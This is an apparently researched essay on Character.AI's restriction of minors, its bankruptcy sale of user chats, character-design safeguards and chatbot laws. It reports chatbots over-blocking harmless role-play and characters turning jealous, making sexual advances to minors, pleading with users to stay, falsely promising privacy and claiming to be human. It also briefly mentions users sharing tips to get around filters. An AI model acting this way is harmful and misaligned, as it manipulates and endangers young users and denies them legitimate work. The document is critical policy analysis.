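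The real threshold could be lower, because the tests did not measure slow escalation or protections for teenagers. It could also be higher, because some minors would move to general assistants, which gave far fewer unsafe answers than any character platform. The displacement argument is serious, but it needs evidence that a large share of teenagers moved to worse sites, not just that those sites exist.

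Character.AI's user figures are only indirect evidence of the effect of restricting minors' access to open-ended chat. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, cites a court filing from October 2026 that put the platform's monthly users at 12 million. In 2025 it had about 20 million, and SiliconANGLE reported that the restriction would affect about 10 percent of them, or 2 million people. The platform therefore lost about 8 million users, roughly four times the number the company had classed as minors. Some of the other users who left may have been minors who had registered as adults. Adults could also have left because of the age checks, the tighter filters or the growing number of competitors.

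According to the same filing, users spent an average of two hours a day on the platform, compared with the 75 minutes reported earlier. The averages may differ because lighter users were more likely to leave, or because the company calculated them differently.

KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* counts at least 2 million children among the 12 million users. If that were right, minors would have made up at least a sixth of active users almost a year after they lost open-ended chat. The number more likely comes from the March 2025 count of accounts registered to minors, many of which may no longer be in use.

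Young people are still interested in chatbots. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reports in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that about eight in ten children in the United Kingdom use them, compared with two-thirds of adults, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. Ofcom did not measure the effects of Character.AI's restriction, so its figures can't show how many of these children used to talk to characters there. But they suggest that a teenager who loses access to one chatbot could easily find another.

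It is also unclear how losing a character so suddenly affects users. Namvarpour and colleagues found grief in users' posts, so some distress was likely when the chats ended. The phase-out gave users time to prepare, but under four weeks was short for someone who had talked to the same character every day for a year. Researchers could survey former users about how they felt in the following months and what they did with the time they had spent chatting. If most spent it with friends or asleep, the case for exclusion would be much stronger.

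### What other companies chose

In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use its general assistant. OpenAI only limits some kinds of role-play for teenagers, while Anthropic excludes minors altogether.

All of these policies except Anthropic's treat role-play and ongoing relationships with characters as the main risk. That seems sensible given Wei and colleagues' results, but users can also come to confide in a general assistant. The obvious alternative to excluding minors is to keep them on supervised accounts, which depends on the supervision working.

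*Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a small test of that approach. In October, researchers registered four ChatGPT accounts to invented 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account. They judged 49 of the first 120 answers harmful. When they asked about suicide and self-harm, the British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes. The American and Canadian parent accounts had received none when the researchers stopped checking, at least five days after the test ended. Four accounts are far too few to estimate how often the warnings fail, but a parent who relied on them could be badly misled.

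### A voluntary rule in bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the court that the company had high legal costs, had struggled to become profitable, and might put off investors worried about lawsuits. He also said that 46 states and territories were investigating it, KQED reports.

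Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice setting nine conditions for any buyer (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). They wanted the buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats and to stop relying on declared birth dates alone. They also wanted characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers removed, and every user given a chance to delete their data before a sale.

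According to Bot Mutiny, the states pointed out that the existing restriction "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". They had been negotiating safety terms with the company, but it filed for bankruptcy before they reached an agreement. A signed settlement might have given them something to enforce against a new owner. Without one, they could only warn buyers and reserve the right to object.

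The standard contract the company offered bidders in November included none of the nine conditions. Under that contract, investigations by attorneys general would also not count as a serious change in the company's condition. Rijo explains that any protection for users would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as the court order approving the sale.

A new owner would have reasons both to keep the restriction and to drop it. Teenagers were keen users, and letting them back in could be an easy way to increase traffic on a platform that has lost many of its users. But lawsuits over harm to minors helped to bankrupt the company, which is seeking to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such a sale could protect a buyer from lawsuits over the company's past conduct, but not over the buyer's own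 conduct. A buyer may keep the restriction for a while out of fear of new lawsuits, but an obligation to keep it would be much more reliable.

### The dispute over chat records

The bankruptcy also raised the question of who would get the chats that minors had already written. On 14 November, Character Technologies chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated in Delaware the day before, as the opening bidder for the app and its user data. The bid was $10 million, and Character Technologies tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge insisted on disclosure, and the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Without that information, the states would have had little basis for judging whether to trust the buyer with children's conversations.

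By late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia were opposing the sale of user data. They said the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including those registered to minors. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the chats were linked to profiles, internet addresses and risk scores the company had given users it flagged. Someone who had told a character about an eating disorder might therefore be identifiable even if the buyer removed their name.

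The states also objected that the proposed terms would not require the buyer to honour requests to delete data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the opening deal depended on a court order allowing the transfer of users' chats without their further consent, and that the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed.

Much of the dispute was about what users had been promised. The attorneys general said the company had told users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Bot Mutiny argues that the company's privacy policy makes no such promise. This matters because one of the bankruptcy protections the states cited applies only when a company has promised not to transfer personal data. The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice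 Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous".

The office also quoted a chatbot on the platform that had told a user their conversation would not be shared without "explicit permission". The company's own product generated this promise, although it is not a privacy policy and the company could reasonably say that nobody there had approved it. A thirteen-year-old is much more likely to have read the promise than the policy.

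The court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how a sale would affect users' privacy. The US Trustee selected Lucy Thompson, a data privacy specialist, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). Giella reports that both the Trustee and the ombudsman had objected to the choice of Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder but withdrew their objections after its backer was named.

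### The auction and the sale hearing

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, over three times its opening offer. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology for $20 million. Disney's deal excludes users' chats. Harrison Dupré reports that Disney also plans to hire most of the company's staff. The new owner could therefore inherit the age checks and filters without many of the people who know how they work.

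When the company announced the results on 2 December, it denied that the deal was a sale of data to a data buyer. Its promise to leave out under-18 users' accounts and data was a substantial concession to the states' main complaint. The promise would also go further than the 2025 restriction, because identified minors would apparently lose the accounts they could use for Stories and for rereading old chats.

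But the exclusion can cover only minors the company has identified. Chats by minors who had registered as adults would still go to the buyer. Someone who confided in a character at 15 in early 2023 is now an adult, and the announcement doesn't make clear whether those earlier chats count as a minor's data. It also gives no plan for the records that are not transferred.

Leaving out the accounts may not remove everything the company learned from them, either. The sale includes its AI models, which Jones argues may derive from data the company had no legal right to collect or use. He wants the court to pause the sale of the data and the models until it knows how the company built them. A pause would be difficult to arrange for a business that is running out of money, and a long one could leave less for creditors. But once the models are sold, it will be much harder to deal with any children's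 data used to train them.

As of 5 December 2026, the sale still needed approval from the bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, who was due to consider it at a hearing on 7 and 8 December. The company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company says that Smirks and Pangs will maintain its safety and privacy standards, but does not mention open-ended chat. Unless the judge's order or another law requires the restriction, the new owner will be free to decide whether a fifteen-year-old can talk to Bodil again.

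## What would age-appropriate design mean for user-made characters?

Character.AI's ban missed minors who had registered as adults, and a future owner may let the others back into open-ended chat. The safety of both groups depends on how the platform works once they are using it. Age-appropriate design means building a service so that its features and default settings suit the ages of the people likely to use it. Britain's statutory code for this works reasonably well for menus, settings and data, but less well for characters, because millions of users write them and a model then generates their dialogue.

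### The Children's Code

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, wrote the Children's Code, which took effect in September 2020 and gave companies a year to adapt. The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022) sets out the code's 15 standards, which apply to online services that handle personal data and are "likely to be accessed by children" in the United Kingdom.

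Under this threshold, the code can apply whether or not a character is aimed at young people. If a creator wrote Bodil the lighthouse keeper for retired sailors, the code would still apply if children were likely to use the site. *The ICO publishes final guidance on "likely to be accessed by children"*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, lists whether children can get in as one factor in judging this. A platform would therefore probably still be covered if any child could evade its age limit with a false birth date.

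These standards matter most here. The last column shows how they might apply to a character platform.

| Standard | What a company should do | On a character platform |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | Make the child's best interests a primary consideration | Ask whether longer chats are good for a fifteen-year-old before building a feature that lengthens them |
| Age-appropriate application | Establish ages with a certainty that fits the risk, or protect everyone | Give doubtful users the teenage version |
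| Default settings | Start with high privacy | Keep a young creator's characters private, where Character.AI's default is public |
| Nudge techniques | Not lead children to give unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings | Stop characters coaxing users to name their school |
| Policies and community standards | Uphold its own published rules | Remove the characters that its guidelines prohibit |

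The code covers personal data, but a character can treat a child badly without misusing that data. For example, the standard on nudging does not clearly cover a character that begs a teenager not to log off, though a regulator could argue that it applies because the plea keeps the teenager typing personal details. Another standard bars uses of children's data "shown to be detrimental to their wellbeing". A model does use what a child types to generate its next reply, but researchers have not yet shown that such chats harm minors in general.

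The code also assumes that a company designs its service and can assess the risks in advance. A company can do both for the form people use to create characters, but not for each of the millions of personas they write with it.

Suppose a fan publishes a chatbot of Ren, the student council president in an invented anime called *Second Bell*. In the greeting, it is raining after school and the user has no umbrella. Ren, who is cold to everyone else, holds out his own without looking at the user. The chatbot has 60 million interactions, many with fifteen-year-olds. A platform can make Ren safer at several points, starting when his creator fills in the character-creation form.

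### Rules and review for creators

Character.AI's keyword filter would allow Ren, because nothing in his text is rude. The filter also allowed the self-described paedophile character that Kieserman and colleagues reported. They argue that platforms need safeguards on how people create and describe characters as well as on conversations.

Human review would catch more, but it is expensive. Reviewing 18 million characters for two minutes each would take 600,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 300 people. Character.AI's guidelines, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines*, put the number of characters in the hundreds of millions, presumably including private ones.

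Reviewing only the popular characters would take much less work. In Lee and Joseph's data, about 48,000 characters received more than 80 percent of all interactions, and one person could read that many in a year. Even if the whole platform had six times as many, five or six reviewers could manage. They would certainly reach Ren, but they would be reading his creator's text, which is innocent.

Wei and colleagues suggest giving creators feedback while they write. They trained a program to pick out the least safe characters from traits such as occupation, personality and relationship to the user. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of unsafe characters it catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The test left out characters of middling safety, so it doesn't show how the program would handle borderline cases. The program was also worse at predicting specific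 problems, such as toxic language, than at predicting overall safety.

It is hard to guess whether such a program would flag Ren, who is cold to everyone except the user. In the benchmark, characters who dislike the user were less safe than average, and those who like the user were slightly safer. If the program did flag Ren, his creator would have to work out what to change. No platform seems to have tried this feedback on real creators.

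### What a label can cover

Writers on the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own rate and tag their stories, so readers can look for a slow romance and avoid graphic violence. Kieserman and colleagues suggest that Character.AI adopt similar tags and trigger warnings, or let users hide characters meant for intimacy. Many platforms already let people filter out adult characters. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* proposes personality labels, similar to film ratings, that would warn users about characters with extreme emotional traits.

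Specific labels would probably be more useful than the usual notice that everything a character says is fiction. Wei and colleagues cite research suggesting that generic trigger warnings may not reduce distress and can make people more anxious beforehand. They propose instead telling users which kinds of unsafe content a character is likely to produce. Kieserman and colleagues caution that people may overlook warnings and that research on whether warnings work is at an early stage.

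Ren would probably get a mild label, such as "school, romance, suitable for teenagers", which would be accurate for the greeting. Forty messages later, the user mentions going to the cinema with friends. Because the model is continuing a story about a boy who is cold to everybody but the user, jealousy is an obvious next step. Ren asks who else will be there, sulks, and wants the user to cancel. The label doesn't cover this behaviour because it still describes only the greeting.

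Young users on Discord complained of this kind of drift. Blake and colleagues quote a 13-year-old who wrote that all the characters kept getting jealous and "DONT ACT LIKE HOW THE DESCRIPTION SAYS". Another young user, playing a 16-year-old, went to a foster father character for comfort, and the character kept trying to touch her. Labels based on these characters' descriptions would not have warned users about this behavior.

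Archive of Our Own avoids this problem because its writers tag a finished text. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be a label based on test conversations. The company could have a program play a teenager in a hundred long chats with Ren, count how often he became possessive or sexual, and repeat the test whenever it changed the model. Kieserman and colleagues also expect that platforms will have to audit what characters say, since nobody can review it before it appears.

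### A smaller catalogue

A platform can also decide which characters teenagers may talk to. Character.AI gave them a narrower selection, which left out characters that other users had reported, according to a September 2025 briefing in eSafety's *LOG 152 Document Set* (2026). Finding bad characters through reports takes little effort, but someone has to have a bad experience and report it first, and a teenager who enjoys Ren's jealousy is unlikely to complain about it.

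The restriction also had gaps. Internet Matters, a British organisation that advises parents, found that minors could still read the greetings of characters they were not allowed to talk to, and some of these greetings set disturbing scenes. The platform blocked the unpredictable conversations but still showed children the greetings, which were the easiest part for staff to check. ParentsTogether Action's testers, using children's accounts, still found many characters that behaved badly.

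Ren is a hard case for whoever chooses the characters in the catalogue. Excluding all romance would remove one of the site's most popular and usually most innocent plots. Including him because of his greeting would ignore what happens after it. If the company excludes him but not the other versions of Ren that fans have published, his admirers will choose one of those.

### Disney's characters

Character.AI removed some of its best-known characters because Disney sent it a cease-and-desist letter in September 2025, demanding that it stop using Disney's characters without permission. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that Disney complained about chatbots based on characters from its own films and from Pixar, *Star Wars* and Marvel. Citing ParentsTogether Action's findings, Disney called some of the chatbots "sexually exploitive and otherwise harmful and dangerous to children". It also accused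 Character.AI of damaging its reputation and infringing its copyrights and trademarks.

Character.AI said that users had made all the characters, that rights-holders could decide how people interacted with them, and that it had taken Disney's down. The removal took about a week. The character described as a paedophile was still online months after Kieserman and colleagues reported it, so Character.AI evidently responded faster to a large company with lawyers than to researchers reporting a danger to children.

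Character.AI removed Elsa, Darth Vader and Mickey Mouse, but Hannah Montana and Percy Jackson were still there in early October, according to Synnistry's *What Disney’s Cease and Desist Means for Character.AI*. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reports that the company had also tried to remove copyrighted characters in late 2024 but missed some.

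Removing a character such as Elsa certainly protects the brand, because she can no longer say anything cruel to a child. It does much less for the child, who can chat with somebody else's princess, run by the same model. Most of the romantic and sexual conversations that ParentsTogether Action described at length involved original characters, which have no studio to complain on a user's behalf. Disney also didn't distinguish in its demand between characters that groomed children and characters that comforted them. Percy Jackson, who was not removed, was the character one young Discord member most liked to talk to during her period.

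Removing familiar characters may still benefit children somewhat. A child who has loved Elsa for years might trust her more than an unfamiliar character, and a site without cartoon heroines is probably less attractive to eight-year-olds. But cartoons remained on the site, and later that autumn ParentsTogether complained that some of the new Stories used cartoon characters to act out disturbing scenes.

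A licence might protect children better than a ban, because a studio that authorises one official Elsa chatbot has a strong commercial reason to test it. Character.AI told Axios that it wanted to offer rights-holders "controlled, engaging and revenue-generating experiences". Disney has since won a licence to some of the company's technology in the bankruptcy auction, so it probably doesn't object to talking characters in general. Licensing would not work for every fandom, since the owner of a violent game may be happy for its soldiers to stay violent. If the makers of *Second Bell* had Ren removed, a fan could still repost him as "Council President" with the same umbrella.

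### A separate model for minors

The trouble usually starts in the replies, so the most direct remedy is to change the model. In late 2024, Character.AI introduced a model for teenagers that it had trained to avoid sensitive or suggestive replies, as Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports. The company also added stricter classifiers, programs that check messages and block those that seem to break the rules. The model might keep Ren shy, and if it failed, a classifier might block the reply.

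The company had a reason not to make this model too cautious. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told Axios that entertainment models should "be fun to talk to". ParentsTogether Action later recorded hundreds of harmful replies to children's accounts, so the combination did not work well enough. It may still have been better than the adult version, but nobody seems to have published a comparison. A researcher could easily make one by sending Ren the same 200 messages from an adult's account and a teenager's, then counting the replies that a parent would object to.

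The model could also limit romance without a blanket ban. Ren could ask before starting a romance, or admire the user and remain a friend, as some young Discord members wanted. A younger teenager's account might allow only the friendship. This would have helped the users who kept having to fend off romantic advances from characters playing siblings and foster parents.

### When filters break harmless stories

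Stricter filters can block harmless role-play, as the Discord members described at length. The platform flagged a dragon attacking a village, and slapstick such as punching and vomiting, though their favourite anime and games contain far worse. A 13-year-old who liked role-playing with mafia bosses wanted to be able to punch one before a warning appeared. Another member wanted to describe scars and wounds. Some requests were less innocent, including one for a detailed account of a character being torn in two.

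Kieserman and colleagues found similar irritation on Reddit, where users exchanged tips for getting around the filters. The researchers warn that heavy restrictions may drive people to less regulated platforms. People do not post when a filter spares them something unpleasant, so user complaints exaggerate the filters' drawbacks. The complaints are still plausible, because even a fairly accurate filter will often interrupt a long story. If it wrongly blocks one harmless message in a hundred, and its errors are independent, a 200-message story has an 87 percent chance of at least one interruption.

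The same members who complained that the filters blocked dragons also complained about unwanted advances, so making the filters stricter or looser overall would worsen one of the problems. A better filter would have to distinguish the dragon, which is part of the role-play the user agreed to, from the foster father, who changes the role-play without the user's agreement.

### Goodbyes, time limits and reminders

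The company directly controls some of a platform's riskiest features, which depend little on what a character improvises. It decides whether Ren can send a notification at midnight saying that he misses the user, and it could turn such messages off for every teenager. Blake and colleagues mention that new characters emailed users to draw them into more chats. One young member wanted reminder calls from some characters but not from an English teacher character who would tell them to go to bed. A separate setting for each character, off by default, would allow that choice.

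Stopping Ren from pleading in the chat would be harder, but the company could measure how often he does it. Testers could say goodbye a hundred times and count the replies that urge them to stay.

Character.AI also showed a notice after an hour's use. When Axios reported on it in December 2024, teenagers could dismiss the notice with a click, though the company planned to change this eventually. A notice that interrupts Ren's confession might annoy the user enough to end the session, or the user might dismiss it without reading it. No published study shows whether the notice shortened sessions.

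Reminders that the character is not a real person have a narrower purpose. They could help someone who believes that a therapist character is a real therapist, but Ren's fans already know that he is a drawing and can be attached to him anyway. The company's slogan, which the eSafety Commissioner quotes as "AI that feels alive", also worked against these reminders. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* suggests a better-timed reminder, in which the character steps out of the story when a user seems to want real-world advice.

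The available evidence covers these measures only in combination. Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, said the company had lost much of its under-18 user base because of the parental reports, filtered catalogue, limits on romance and time notices, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. The measures therefore changed behaviour, but while some of those teenagers may have gone to bed earlier, others may have moved to another site or opened new accounts claiming to be adults.

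### Crisis messages and parental reports

When a user typed phrases related to suicide or self-harm, Character.AI showed a pop-up that referred them to a helpline. According to the Australian officials' briefing, this was the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, an American service that would be of little use to a teenager in Australia. A system that looks for phrases can also miss someone who describes their despair indirectly, and can interrupt someone writing a sad story.

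Blake and colleagues call the practice of blocking the chat and giving a generic phone number "widely adopted but under-evidenced". They report that users had mixed reactions and that some deliberately got around the block. They would rather have young people help design the referral, so that it offers support they might accept. In Ren's case, the platform could pause the story and ask, out of character, whether the user was talking about themselves. That would be clearer than having Ren read out a number, though researchers would need to test whether more users then sought help.

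The platform can also involve parents. Character.AI's Parental Insights, which the teenager had to switch on, reported how long the teenager spent on the site, which characters they talked to most and for how long, but not what anyone said. In the two lawsuits Axios described in 2024, the parents of all three children said they had not known their children used the platform. An optional report like this would not have told them.

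Ren's entry might read "nine hours this week", which would tell a parent that Ren was taking up a lot of time, but not whether Ren was helping with revision or discouraging the teenager from seeing friends. Showing parents the messages would answer that, but it would also expose a teenager's most private writing. Even a list of character names could reveal too much. If it included the "closeted transgender therapist", one of the characters mentioned on Discord, it could out a teenager to a hostile parent. Under the Children's Code, a service that lets parents monitor a child's activity should show the child an obvious sign when they are being monitored. eSafety planned to ask the company whether safety would ever come before privacy, for instance when it might need to contact the police. An alert limited to signs of serious danger seems a reasonable compromise, if it works reliably.

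### Different safeguards for different characters

Most of these measures apply to all characters in the same way. Blake and colleagues propose matching the measures to the purpose of the chat and to the seven types of character that young people described.

| Purpose | Features they suggest | Safeguards they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration (comfort) | A tab for "cosy" characters; comfort timed around exams | Mood check-ins, pauses in long sessions, suggestions of other activities |
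| Exploration (creativity and testing limits) | Maps, branching plots, characters who can die | Stepping out of the story when the user wants real advice |
| Transformation (working through an experience) | A journal of new insights | A debrief afterwards, and links to trusted human support |

The proposal helps explain the complaints about filters, since a villain in a battle needs to be able to act cruelly but a comforting character should not. It also fits Wei and colleagues' finding that safety varies with personality and relationship. But nobody has tested whether matched safeguards work better than uniform ones, and Blake and colleagues offer them as a starting point for designers.

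The platform would first have to work out what the user wants. One person might talk to Ren for comfort after a bad day, another to see how rude he can get, and a third to practise asking somebody out. A fourth might do all three in an evening. Blake and colleagues leave open how a system could tell healthy experiments from worrying ones when users switch like this. A label for Ren's type would also go out of date during the chat, just as his content label did.

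Reading users' moods and motives would mean collecting very sensitive information about minors. The ICO wants profiling switched off by default unless the company has a compelling reason that takes account of the child's best interests. Preventing a crisis might qualify, but it would be alarming if a bankrupt company's assets for sale included a running record of a fifteen-year-old's moods.

Asking users what kind of story they want would be less intrusive. Before Ren offers his umbrella, the user could choose between an adventure, a friendship and a slow romance, and change the choice at any time. In an adventure, the filter could then allow a sword fight but block a sudden proposal. Some thirteen-year-olds would pick whichever option allowed the most, so the platform would still need firm limits that applied to every option.

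## What does the law require?

As of December 2026, the main American laws in force on companion chatbots require platforms to do little more than tell users they are talking to AI and respond when someone mentions suicide. Much stricter rules begin in 2027. New York will in effect stop platforms from offering most role-play characters to minors, while California will limit minors' chats to two hours a day by default and restrict simulated romance. Congress has debated several bills but passed none, and regulators have mostly relied on laws not written for chatbots.

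### The main American rules

Twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The table compares laws from California and New York with the GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate.

| Rule | Which chatbots | When age matters | Main duties to minors | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Those that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | When the company knows a user is a minor | Disclosure, break reminders, some limits on sexual content | January 2026 |
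| California SB 1119 | The same | The company must determine age or protect everyone as a child | Time limits, crisis protocol, measures against simulated romance | Mostly July 2027 |
| New York Article 48 | Almost any conversational AI without a narrow purpose | The company must check age before offering restricted features | None of 12 "unsafe" features | January 2027 |
| GUARD Act | Those that simulate a relationship or emotional interaction, including as fictional characters | The company must verify that each user is an adult | No access | Not passed |

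SB 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) would probably cover Bodil, the invented lighthouse keeper, because a lonely user could talk to her every evening for months. The law exempts video game chatbots that can discuss only the game, so an official Bodil inside *Saltlamp* who could discuss only its lamps and reefs would be exempt, but the fan's version on Character.AI would not.

A company that runs companion chatbots must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it must disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might be misled. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and suggest a break every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbots from producing sexual images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. This wording does not clearly cover written sex scenes, which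 is a serious gap because most characters communicate in text.

New York's earlier law, Article 47, has been in force since November 2025 and has a narrower definition. According to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), it covers systems that remember users between sessions, ask unprompted questions about their emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A possessive boyfriend character might do all three, but Bodil might never ask about users' emotions.

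### California's new law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the law builds on a ballot initiative that OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed and then paused.

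The text of *SB 1119* published by GovBuddy (2026) sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. It also turns off push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations, with looser memory rules for 16- and 17-year-olds. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so a teenager whose parents never link one keeps the limits until 18.

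Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour. Ren, the invented student council president, could not express romantic interest in a child, claim to be human, discourage breaks or suggest hiding the chats from parents. The list also includes excessive praise and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

When a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the company must either notify a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. It must tell the child if it is notifying a parent, and it need not do so if that would put the child at risk of serious harm. Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents, but the law lets them offer the helpline instead.

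The law seems to leave a six-month gap in early 2027. It deletes SB 243's duties to known minors without delaying that change, which should therefore take effect in January, as most new California laws do. The replacement duties start in July. In between, the state's companion chatbot law may require less for known minors than it does now.

A company that bars minors avoids most of the new duties. It must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but the time limits and the rules on romance apply only to companies that admit children. If the age check mistakenly admits a fifteen-year-old, those limits apparently don't apply to the child's chats. The child also could not sue under SB 1119, which allows suits only for breaches of duties that such a company doesn't have, though other laws might help. These rules give Character.AI's new owner a good legal reason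 to keep excluding minors, but less reason to make the characters safe for those who get in.

Independent audits begin in 2029, but companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. A platform that sold at auction for about $32 million is unlikely to need an audit soon.

### New York's twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, Article 48, on 28 October 2026. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion chatbots. It exempts customer service, research and technical tools that can't discuss anything else.

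The unsafe features include promoting self-harm, encouraging secrecy and generating sexually explicit material. They also include any output suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, is alive or feels human emotions, and any output implying a personal or professional relationship with the user. Bodil's greeting, "You're the new assistant? Hold this", breaks both of these last two rules.

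A platform could not offer minors a chatbot that speaks as Bodil, and it would have to withhold her from anyone whose age it had not checked. It could probably still offer minors a narrator who tells a story about Bodil without speaking as her. The law does not mention fan fiction or role-play, but it would ban most of the characters that young Discord members described, including the demon who comforted one of them about a maths test.

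Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that with such broad wording "it’s unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". That uncertainty matters most for general assistants. For example, telling a student that her essay is excellent might be honest feedback or flattery, which is another of the 12 features.

### The proposed federal ban

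The GUARD Act would go furthest by barring minors from AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026).

The committee also narrowed the bill, which would originally have required age checks for nearly every chatbot. The amended version in Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025) requires them only for AI companions. The committee also made the definition of an AI companion fit character platforms better. A chatbot can now count as one if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and presents itself as a persistent fictional character.

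Companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult, and recheck users' ages periodically. Millions of adults would lose access on the first day on a platform like Character.AI. A company could be fined up to $250,000 per offence for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that engaged minors in sexually explicit conduct or induced them to attempt suicide.

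### What does a company gain by not knowing?

Under SB 243, a company has extra duties toward a user only when it knows that the user is a minor. If 100,000 minors use a platform and 60,000 enter their real birth dates, the company must give the extra protections to those 60,000. If it stops asking for birth dates, it may not have to give them to anyone. A better age-detection system would extend the duties to more users, so a company that cares mainly about cost has a reason not to build one.

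The meaning of "knows" is also uncertain. If a model puts the chance that a user is a minor at 80 percent, it's unclear whether a court would call that knowledge. The rule has advantages, since adults don't have to show a document and a company can't be punished for failing to guess somebody's age. The American COPPA rule protects under-13s on general-audience services in a similar way.

A company benefits much less from not knowing its users' ages if the law requires it to check them. In New York, a company may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. California lets a company skip the check if it gives all users the children's protections. Character.AI would be unlikely to choose that option because it would have to suppress romance for adults.

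Under a duty to check, a company no longer gains by not asking users' ages, but it may gain by choosing a less accurate method. If one lawful method catches 90 percent of minors and another catches 70 percent, the weaker one leaves the company in this example with 20,000 more minors whom it may treat as adults. It will also annoy fewer adults.

New York requires companies to use age-checking methods that reasonably guard against evasion. They must offer more than one method, including one that either needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous, and must delete the age data immediately after the check. The attorney general can write more detailed rules. But the law sets no maximum error rate, so regulators and companies will probably argue over what is reasonable.

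The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a New York business group's memo on an earlier version of the bill, objected that the age-check requirement contradicted the "actual knowledge" test. The final text still defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. But the two provisions can work together, because the company must check everyone's age before offering the restricted features, and the knowledge test then protects it if a reasonable check gets someone's age wrong.

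### Rules outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act has a lighter requirement. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty doesn't depend on the user's age. The act also bans AI that exploits age-related vulnerabilities in a way likely to cause significant harm, but regulators would struggle to prove this with the current evidence on character platforms.

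Britain's Online Safety Act applies to services where users share content. Ofcom, which enforces it, said in November 2024 that this includes chatbots that users make for other users, and that what those chatbots produce counts as user-generated content. A character platform therefore has to assess risks to children, as a social network does. It must also use highly effective age checks to keep children away from pornography and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

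Australia's online safety codes similarly tie age checks to content. Since March 2026, they have required companies to check users' ages if their companion chatbots can produce sexual material or encourage self-harm. Bodil would raise few problems under these codes if she could do neither, whereas New York objects to a chatbot presenting itself as a person, whatever it says.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. The draft called for a special mode for minors, a guardian's consent before a minor could use emotional companionship services, and a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Companies would have had to identify likely minors, switch them to the special mode, and offer a way to appeal. An adult mistaken for a minor would have lost some features until the appeal succeeded.

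### Were these laws written for the wrong product?

Kieserman and colleagues argue that lawmakers have artificial partners in mind rather than role-play scenes. Their criticism is strongest for rules about what a chatbot may claim to be. In November 2026, an Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI told Phillips, a law lecturer at the University of Leicester, that it was "quite human, I assure you" (*The Ticker Tape*). A reasonable adult who knows that Wilde died in 1900 is unlikely to be misled, so SB 243 might not require a notice, but the same joke made to a minor would break New York's new rule.

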